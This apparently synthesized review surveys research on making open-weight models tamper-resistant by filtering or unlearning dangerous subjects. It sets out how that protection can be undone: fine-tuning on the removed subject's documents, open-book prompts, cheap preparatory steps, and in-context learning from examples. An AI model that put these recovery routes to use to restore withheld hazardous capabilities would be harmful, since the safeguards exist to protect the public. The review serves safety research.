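A toy calculation in Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, helps explain how knowledge can disappear from a model's answers but stay in its weights. The model has a single weight that starts at zero. Training once on a secret, which is either +1 or −1, moves the weight a tenth of the way there, to +0.1 or −0.1. The model then trains on fifty harmless examples whose correct answer is always zero, and each one shrinks the weight by a tenth, leaving it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's answers are now all practically zero, so a test of them finds nothing,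 but the sign of the weight still shows whether the secret was +1 or −1.

### Training without the subject

A model trained on filtered data should contain much less hidden knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. One model trained on the unfiltered data as a baseline.

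The filter had two stages. A larger language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy subject, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, could then examine the rest and restore those that used the terms but weren't about the subject. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

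The strictest filter in the study used the word list alone and removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final one. A milder version added the classifier in the final phase only, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96 percent.

WMDP was an awkward measure of what the models had missed because it is a multiple-choice test, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. A model that knows no virology but has had plenty of practice at exams can therefore appear partly competent. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never compares the options. For each question, they calculated the probability the model gave each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted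 the most probable answer as its choice. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

The researchers found no loss in general knowledge across 53 subjects outside biology, common sense about everyday objects or the ability to follow a passage of text. But they warn that deleting so many documents may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for two passes through the 24,453 proxy documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still performed worse than the baseline afterward. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most.

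In the clearest contrast with the 2024 studies, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the proxy subject, because unrelated text can't restore knowledge a model never learned. The same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that, like RMU, hides knowledge by scrambling a model's internal activity in response to harmful text.

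The experimenters stopped training at 305 million tokens, and full recovery could take more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as the amount needed to undo the filter, which the experiment did not show. The paper does give a useful estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, so even a model that resists all 10,000 steps has been tested against only about $50 worth of training.

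O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching the models false information would work better than filtering alone. They had Claude rewrite the proxy documents with wrong facts, subtly wrong in one version and wildly wrong in another, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, the scores partly reflect familiarity with the language of biology rather than knowledge of the subject.

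### Ignorant but quick to learn

Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtering caused the *Deep Ignorance* models to relearn slowly. They report that after a preparatory step that takes little compute and leaves the filtered model's answers unchanged, 293 updates were enough for it to match the baseline on the questions used for fine-tuning, with a score of 69.3 percent against the baseline's 68.9.

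Questions held back from the fine-tuning are a better measure, since a model can memorise the others. The filtered model scored 45.3 percent on these questions without the step and 54.0 percent with it, while the baseline scored 60.0 percent. The step therefore closed more than half of the gap. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no" protective effect of its own. Their evidence is limited to three short runs whose scores varied by several points, and nobody knows whether the effect would last over thousands of training steps. Even so, the finding gives good reason to doubt that the number of training steps a model needs to recover the knowledge is a fixed property of that model.

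Rosati and colleagues' theoretical point is harder to answer. Removing information from a model does not guarantee a minimum time to relearn it. They construct a mathematical example in which a model contains no information about the target and learns it in a single step. Similarly, someone who has never studied Spanish may still learn it in a few months because they already speak Italian. Deeb and Roger's test can show whether a fact was hidden or erased, but a model may also relearn an erased fact quickly if the rest of the model is well suited to learning it.

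### The open-book test

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the proxy collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test twice, "closed-book" with the question alone and "open-book" with the abstract in the prompt.

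The filtered models did well on open-book tests, which supplied the relevant text. They didn't know the findings, but they could still read a technical abstract in the field and pick out the sentence they needed. The filter had removed reports about the subject but not the English, general biology and reading ability needed to understand them, which a developer would not want to remove.

The test provides little evidence about more demanding uses of a source, because each question came with the passage that contained its answer. A person with a practical aim would have to know which papers to look for and combine findings from several of them.

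Circuit breaking performed better on the open-book test, because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject even when the facts are in the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the open-book questions, and they also did better than models with filtering alone when the prompt contained sixteen worked examples. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, every model failed, including those with both safeguards.

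The weakness can be an advantage for a company that doesn't release its model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter a sensitive subject out of the model and connect it to a database on that subject only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get a useful assistant, while other customers would get the filtered model without the database.

### Filtering words instead of documents

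Deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses brief mentions of the unwanted subject in the documents it keeps. One sample document in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a method of growing vegetables with very little water and mentions in passing that the method lowers the risk of food-borne illness. A document filter must keep or remove the whole document, while a token filter can block only the few medical words.

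The paper, from early 2026, tested withholding medicine while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. In one version, the models could read the medical words but were not trained to predict them. In the other, which worked better, a blank replaced each of those words. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

The 7,000-fold slowdown reported for the largest model means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering whole documents caused only about a 30-fold slowdown. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their free-form answers misused medical terms, with one describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

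These figures are much smaller when the model is fine-tuned on real medical articles. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model that had undergone RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. An outsider who has medical articles doesn't depend on what remains in a filtered dataset. On this evidence, document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported.

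### Keeping a subject in removable weights

Filters depend on labels, and labels are often wrong. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the *Deep Ignorance* filter had to flag more irrelevant documents than relevant ones to catch 98 percent of its target documents. Shilov and colleagues' alternative, like Anthropic's "off switch", confines the sensitive subject to a small set of weights that the developer can later remove.

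Training documents labelled sensitive changed only these reserved weights. The model processed clearly harmless documents without the reserved weights, and unlabelled documents could change any weight. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for image generators.

The main advantage is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. In a small experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let all of it through as ordinary training text. The finished model had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Measurements of the training updates confirmed that once labelled Spanish had shaped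 the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too.

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their removable-weights method with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, while the strictly filtered model and the one with removable weights both needed 92 million. The removable-weights method therefore resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but it required 5 or 6 percent more computation.

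The filtered model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, about two-thirds of what the unfiltered model had used to learn it (3.7 percent of the original 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million). Relearning should take that much text if the filtered model really lacked the knowledge, although both models were far too small to know much biology.

### Pushing against the subject during training

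After filtering, a model may still learn about the withheld subject from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, also trains the model against that subject. They first removed the 20% of their training text that a classifier rated most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them.

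Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage all closely related knowledge, as it did with the invented families. During pretraining the damage was limited, probably because ordinary training kept repairing the other knowledge. Biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, was still damaged more than under filtering alone. The damage, measured by the probability the models assigned to correct answers to biology questions, was about twice as great in the smallest model and about a third greater in the largest.

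They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion weights, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, the token-filtered model 0.23 million, and the DETER model 2.09 million, just over 20 times as many as the filtered model. Adding RMU to a filtered model raised the figure only to 0.15 million.

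Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both amounts are small, despite the factor of 20 between them, and that every model they tested caught up. A novel is about 0.10 million tokens long, so 2.09 million tokens is about 20 novels. The advantage also depends on the measure. On medical exam questions, the DETER model had lost its lead over the token-filtered model by the end of the fine-tuning.

### Why the costs don't match

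The experiments disagree enormously about how much text on the withheld subject a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Study | Model and subject | After RMU | After document filtering | After a newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | 13 million tokens | 85–92 million | 92 million (removable weights) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) | 0.10 million | 0.23 million (token filtering), 2.09 million (DETER) |
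| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, proxy biology | not tested | more than 305 million | not tested |

The figures after filtering differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Model size can't explain this, since the middle-sized model has the lowest figure.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured catching up. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to factual questions. The other two studies measured how well a model predicts the next token of a text, which depends heavily on vocabulary, phrasing and layout. A model can learn from a novel's length of medical articles that a results section follows a methods section and that patients receive a placebo, but that is far too little text to learn what thousands of trials found.

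Glarou and Jaggi's choice of text makes recovery look especially easy. Their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the fine-tuning and the test both used research articles. Fine-tuning on research articles gives a filtered model more practice with the format than the unfiltered model had, so it can match the unfiltered model on the test without having learned as much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, every model had already learned the style of an encyclopedia, so fine-tuning had to supply the biology itself.

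The ratios within one study are therefore more reliable than the totals. They show that filtering is at least somewhat more durable than unlearning a finished model, by a factor of 1.5 in one case and about 7 in another. None of the totals is a good estimate of what it would take to restore a dangerous ability in a leading model.

### Whether larger models relearn faster

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so they might relearn filtered knowledge from less text. Glarou and Jaggi's results for filtering alone fit this, though the effect is slight. The text needed fell from 0.13 million tokens for a model with 113 million weights to 0.10 million for one with about 1 billion. But the larger model needs roughly nine times as much computation per token, so the total computation rose about sevenfold. The larger model would therefore be harder to retrain for an outsider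 short of computing power, but slightly easier for one short of documents, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be scarce.

The newer methods worked better in larger models. DETER's advantage over filtering rose with model size from 3-fold to 4-fold, 14-fold and then 20-fold, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. In the bilingual experiment, less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights of larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovery cost more for larger biological models trained without data on certain viruses, but no more than about $80 even for the largest.

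Before any fine-tuning, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widens with size, in both the token-filtering paper and Anthropic's tests of removable modules. Filtered models still improve at the withheld subject as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered models do. A developer who worries about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a beginner through a hazardous procedure, needs to know whether the filtered model will reach that level, which the size of the gap doesn't show.

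A 7,000-fold slowdown, for example, means that the filtered model is only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Leading developers use far more than 7,000 times the computation that went into this 1.8-billion-weight research model. If the slowdown stayed the same, a filtered model trained with that much computation would be better at medicine than the unfiltered research model was. The slowdown has so far grown with model size, so reaching that level would take more computation than this estimate suggests, but nobody has measured the slowdown anywhere near the scale of a leading model.

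The token-filtering paper warns that the trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Larger models also train on more text, so a filter with a constant error rate will miss more relevant documents. If it misses one in a thousand, it lets through ten of 10,000 such documents but 1,000 of a million. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately corrupted training data, in which the number of corrupted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter that is good enough for a small model may therefore let too much through for a large one.

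When the token-filtering researchers randomly flipped some of their labels, a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing all text that looks even slightly suspicious, but this also makes the model worse at other subjects.

### Missing facts and missing skill

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts or the ability to predict text. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't handle a skill such as programming, because the test requires that learning some items doesn't help with the rest. Unrelated dates meet that requirement, but someone who has worked through 900 programming exercises can probably do most of the next hundred, since the exercises share methods.

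The same difference affects how much data an outsider needs to restore what was removed. They have to find and supply nearly all of the filtered facts, but for a skill they need only enough examples for the model to learn the method, which it can then apply to other cases. This may be why talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, fixed nearly as many bugs as its web-trained twin after the same fine-tuning, though both were poor programmers.

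Filters are also better at finding facts than at finding the sources of a skill. The classifier in the token-filtering paper marks words about medicine, but the developer wants to remove whatever makes a model good at medicine, and some of that is in text about other subjects. For example, a statistics textbook helps a model interpret a clinical trial, and no medical filter would remove it.

The tests have the same bias. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP doesn't measure dangerous capability directly, since real misuse might require a system to interpret images or operate tools. But the open-book test shows that the most basic skill, understanding a technical passage, survived the removal of nearly every document on the subject.

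A developer who filters out a subject's literature can therefore make its facts laborious to restore, if they are hard to find elsewhere. But a model may recover a dangerous skill from a moderate number of examples, and it may already have learned most of that skill from text on neighbouring subjects.

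## Skills learned on the spot from a book or from play

Anyone who can prompt a model can try in-context learning, whereas fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. Models can find a fact in a supplied passage, as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did with biology abstracts, but learning a skill takes more than finding the right sentence. Researchers have tested how much material a capable model needs to learn one. In one test, a model has to use a grammar book to translate a language it has never encountered. In another, it has to work out the rules and aim of a game by playing it.

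### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary of it and a grammar of about 500 pages. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models extracts from the grammar, a word list and several hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate 50 new sentences in each direction. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

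In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in a whole grammar book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out several weaknesses in the comparison. The test sentences were few, short and easy, and the human learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Google also had this learner, who was not fluent, rate both the model's translations and their own. The result is better evidence that a model can reach a beginner's level from one book than that it can match a good human student.

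### Example sentences and grammar rules

One of the book's examples begins *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* means dog, *sor* means fish, *na* means consume, and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. The book also explains such endings in ordinary prose. A reader with enough examples might work out the rule for *-at* without that explanation, but could not work out the word for fish from any rule about endings.

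Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations to find out which the models were using. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Google's model, with different parts of the material in its prompt. Their scoring method also accounts for word order, so the scores below cannot be compared with those of Tanzer and colleagues.

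| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
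| The whole book, word list and the same 400 pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Nearly all of the book's benefit came from its examples. The examples alone scored slightly higher than the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in a prompt also predicted the score well. Even the explanations, then, probably helped mainly because they mention Kalamang words, although a comparison of so few prompts can't rule out a small contribution from the rules themselves.

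The best prompt for its length held only about 800 words, or about 60 sentence pairs at the average length of the book's examples. For each sentence, a program searched the book's 1,239 examples for ones that resembled the words to be translated, and gave the model five per word. The model therefore needed few examples at a time, but someone first had to collect more than a thousand for the program to choose from.

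The number of examples a model needs depends largely on how much of the skill is arbitrary. In the puzzle collections ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 solved 98.5 percent of the first collection and 95.8 percent of the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A few examples can be enough because each rule is short. A language, by contrast, has thousands of words with arbitrary meanings, and a learner has to encounter each one.

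### Withholding theory or withholding examples

If the Kalamang results carry over to dangerous subjects, a developer who removed textbooks on such a subject but left worked examples in other documents would have removed the less useful part. Someone trying to restore the subject through a prompt would also do better with a modest set of relevant examples than with a long treatise.

The finding may not extend to subjects with more compact theories. In physics, a single equation covers cases that no list of examples could, and the attack on HAWK began with a theorem. Translation also makes little direct use of grammatical theory. Aycock and colleagues tested the model on two tasks that use it more, telling a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one and labelling the parts of words. The book's explanations still helped little, but adding a condensed list of the language's grammatical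 features to the examples gave the best results on both tasks by a small margin. Visser wrote the book for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have worked better.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model and, unlike current models, did not reason at length before answering. A model that works through a sentence step by step has more chances to apply a rule. Newer research uses Kalamang for other purposes. *Cartridges* (2025) tests a way to compress long texts for a model, and *SIEVE* (2026) tests a way to train a text's content into the weights. Both supply grammar, vocabulary and sentence pairs together, so their scores are little help in judging whether a stronger model learns more from explanations.

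### A game with no instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a square. No instructions explain what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned.

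In the game cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and, in the top left corner, a pattern that the player must reproduce to win. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint, and the container's orientation determines which side gets painted. A player who tries each key will soon see what it does, but still has to guess that the pattern is the target and plan the turns and dips that will produce it.

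*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a fairly good first-time human player needs by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the person took 10 scores 1 percent on that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched the human on the first three and then got stuck would score 40 percent. If it had needed twice as many actions as the human on those three levels, it would score 10 percent.

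ARC Prize describes human performance as 100 percent, which means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### From under 1 percent to 100

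When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the next generation of models and found that they often noticed what a key did without grasping why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen the container rotate within four actions and had seen that the paint worked within six, but it never combined the two and scored zero. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

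Winning a level didn't always help either. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on its mistaken theory and clicking on targets.

Part of the early difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible in short strings of text, and no longer found that people needed fewer actions than the models.

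Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard test setup and 99.9 percent with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapted one. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

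With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The 99.9 percent run still cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, far more than the $13 or so per game that ARC Prize paid its human testers.

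### What the adapted setup changes

The two setups differ mainly in what a model can remember. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, it found that the standard setup's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures.

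OpenAI's alternative keeps the model's reasoning and summarises older material when space runs out. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize's adapted setup handles reasoning and older material the same way for GPT-6 Astra, and gives it no hints about the games.

The higher score, from the adapted setup, is the better guide to what a person could achieve by using a model to recover a withheld skill. A model whose weights don't change can keep what it learns only in its prompt or its notes, so it loses the skill if the software discards them. The human players could remember their earlier moves, and a person trying to recover a skill would normally let the model remember too. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the higher score depends on the surrounding software, which is a fair complaint about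 comparisons between companies.

Users can also build a memory for a model themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available Chinese model, to play games offline on a single graphics processor. The system tests a guess about a game with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition without training on the test games.

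### Whether practice on similar games matters

Developers may have trained their models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games show the format, and a model could generate many more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that something like this had happened with the older puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 was given grids of numbers with no mention of colours, it referred to the numbers in its reasoning by the colours the puzzles use for them. One of Frieder's submissions also switched during the contest to weights that reinforcement learning had adjusted beforehand.

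ARC Prize limited how much practice can help by designing the private games to have little in common with the public ones. Preparation for particular games also transferred poorly in its early tests. Software that researchers had designed around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of a different game, but left it at 0 on another. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later improvement came from practice, because developers don't publish their training games.

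Such practice, if it happened, weakens the claim that the models learned how to approach unfamiliar games without being taught. They could have learned in training to try every key, keep notes and suspect that a pattern in the corner is a target. They would still have had to discover what the keys do in a private game and how to win it. Models could likewise apply general habits from training to a withheld subject while having to discover its specifics. Developers deliberately train models to investigate unfamiliar programs, run tests and learn from errors, and filtering out a subject does not remove those habits.

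The games are less informative about subjects that require a lot of prior knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models reason well only in fields where they have broad knowledge and can check their answers exactly. Later scores do not refute this, because the games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and other agents, which any leading model has, and a player can discover everything else on the screen. A model trained without a science's literature lacks much more than the rules of a small game, and may not understand what it observes.

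### Where the examples or feedback would come from

In both the Kalamang and game cases, the model had something to learn from when it needed the skill. A model also has to be capable enough to use such material, since talkie could write only the simplest Python even with a few sample functions in its prompt. Without examples or feedback, a capable model would have to work out the withheld skill from what it already knew.

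If somebody has written down examples of a skill, a model may be able to get them from a web search or a user. A developer can filter these examples out of the training data but can't remove them from other people's computers. Learning from examples works best for a skill with a few general patterns, such as writing in an unfamiliar programming language whose manual includes sample programs, and works badly for a collection of separate measurements.

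A model gets plenty of feedback from software it can run, and even better feedback from the games, where every action has an immediate and predictable effect, mistakes do no lasting harm, and the player can restart a level. Laboratory feedback is slow, so a model that needed half as many attempts as a person would save a great deal of time there, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model stays that efficient when results are noisy. Partial success can also mislead. In ka59, the model won a level with a wrong theory and never recovered, and a chemist misled by one lucky result might waste months.

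Filtering should protect best when a model answers a single question with no tools and no material from the user, because it then gets no examples or feedback. The protection weakens if the model can work for hours and keep files. Its weights don't change, but a user can save its notes on what worked and give them to another copy, which then starts with worked examples.

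## Controlled tests of combining separately learned skills

Some withheld skills are combinations of skills that a model already has, and there are too many of these for a developer to list. A model with 1,000 skills can combine four of them, in any order, in about 41 billion ways. A training set with one 100-word example of each would run to about four trillion words. If each step uses the result of the one before, order matters and the total is nearly a trillion combinations. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that no system can learn every combined task separately. It has to learn the simple skills and how to combine them.

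If a model could perform only the combinations of skills in its training data, a developer could leave out a dangerous combination with some confidence that the model would be unable to perform it, but not if the model could combine its skills freely. Researchers were already testing which description is closer to the truth several years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### SCAN and Skill-Mix

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands that a model must translate into actions. A model that has learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left", even though that command never appeared in its training.

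SCAN is still hard for models of moderate size. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on it. The models got 69 to 79 percent of test commands right when the commands combined turning left with other actions in new ways, but only 12 to 23 percent when the answers were longer than any in training. In both cases, reinforcement learning did slightly better than imitation of correct answers. The models trained by imitation often erred by repeating a pattern from their training instead of the one the command called for.

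Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, moved the question to ordinary language. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as testing whether a model can write text that combines several specified skills. For example, a model might have to write two sentences about gardening that contain both a metaphor and a circular argument. With enough skills in the request, there are so many possible combinations that the model is unlikely to have seen a suitable answer in training. But nobody can check which combinations appeared in a large model's training text. Later experiments avoid this problem by teaching the model skills under names that exist nowhere else.

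### Functions with meaningless names

The cleanest test is to teach a model to compute *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) in separate exercises, never show it the two together, and then ask for *f*(*g*(*x*)). Yuan, Chen and colleagues did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using 25 functions that alter strings of letters. One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another reverses a string, so applying both in turn gives "saehit". The functions had names such as "func_16" that didn't reveal what they did.

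The researchers started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They showed it the code of each function, had it work through examples and kept the correct solutions. Then they deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these solutions, so that it learned to apply each function from the name alone. Next, they divided the functions into two groups. The model practised on functions from one group, and the researchers tested it on the other, whose functions it had learned one at a time but never combined.

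Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and was close to zero on chains of three. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved 64 percent of the pairs made from the other group of functions, about 30 percent of the chains of three and 15 percent of the chains of four, though it had never practised on more than two functions at once.

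Imitation did much worse with the same practice problems. The model attempted the pairs, and the researchers then trained it to reproduce only its correct answers. It solved 15 percent of the test pairs and never more than 2.6 percent of the chains of three. Both methods used the model's own attempts, so the quality of the solutions can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning also uses failures, by making the model less likely to repeat attempts that did worse than others on the same problem. This may have mattered a great deal, because the failures had so much in common. On chains of three, the model trained by imitation ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers and misread the order of the functions in more than a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination. Its most common error, in 55 percent of cases, was misapplying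 a single function.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found a similar contrast in a model that learned to replace symbols according to simple rules. Training by imitation improved the model at first but then stopped helping. With reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

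That last comparison bears on a long-running dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Sceptics argue that it only makes the model's best answers more frequent, so the original model would catch up if it had enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The original model caught up on single functions and pairs, but on chains of five the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. In contrast, Fu and Liu found that their models trained by imitation did about as well as the others when allowed several attempts. The sceptics seem to be right about problems that a model can already solve occasionally, but wrong about some harder ones. Someone could therefore recover a skill that a model already shows occasionally by asking it many times, without further training.

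### Practice on one subject helps with another

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice at combining string functions would help models with Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 95, 14 and 18 and the target is 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers taught some of the models the basic skills of Countdown in the first stage, but gave none of them reinforcement learning on the game.

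A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown, with no further practice, solved about 17 percent of the puzzles with three numbers. Practice on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and practice that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent. On puzzles with four numbers, the model that had practised on pairs solved about 6 percent and the others almost none. A model that had practised on pairs but never learned the basic skills failed completely.

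This is the paper's most important result for developers. Leaving a dangerous combination of skills out of the training data may not help much, because a model can learn to combine skills by practising on harmless subjects. Leaving out one of the component skills worked far better, at least in this small experiment, but the components of a dangerous skill are often useful skills, such as reading code.

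### Skills that did not combine

Models did much worse in other experiments from 2025. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill. The model often improved a lot on the individual skills. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 percent. But on problems that required both skills, it usually improved by only a few points or not at all.

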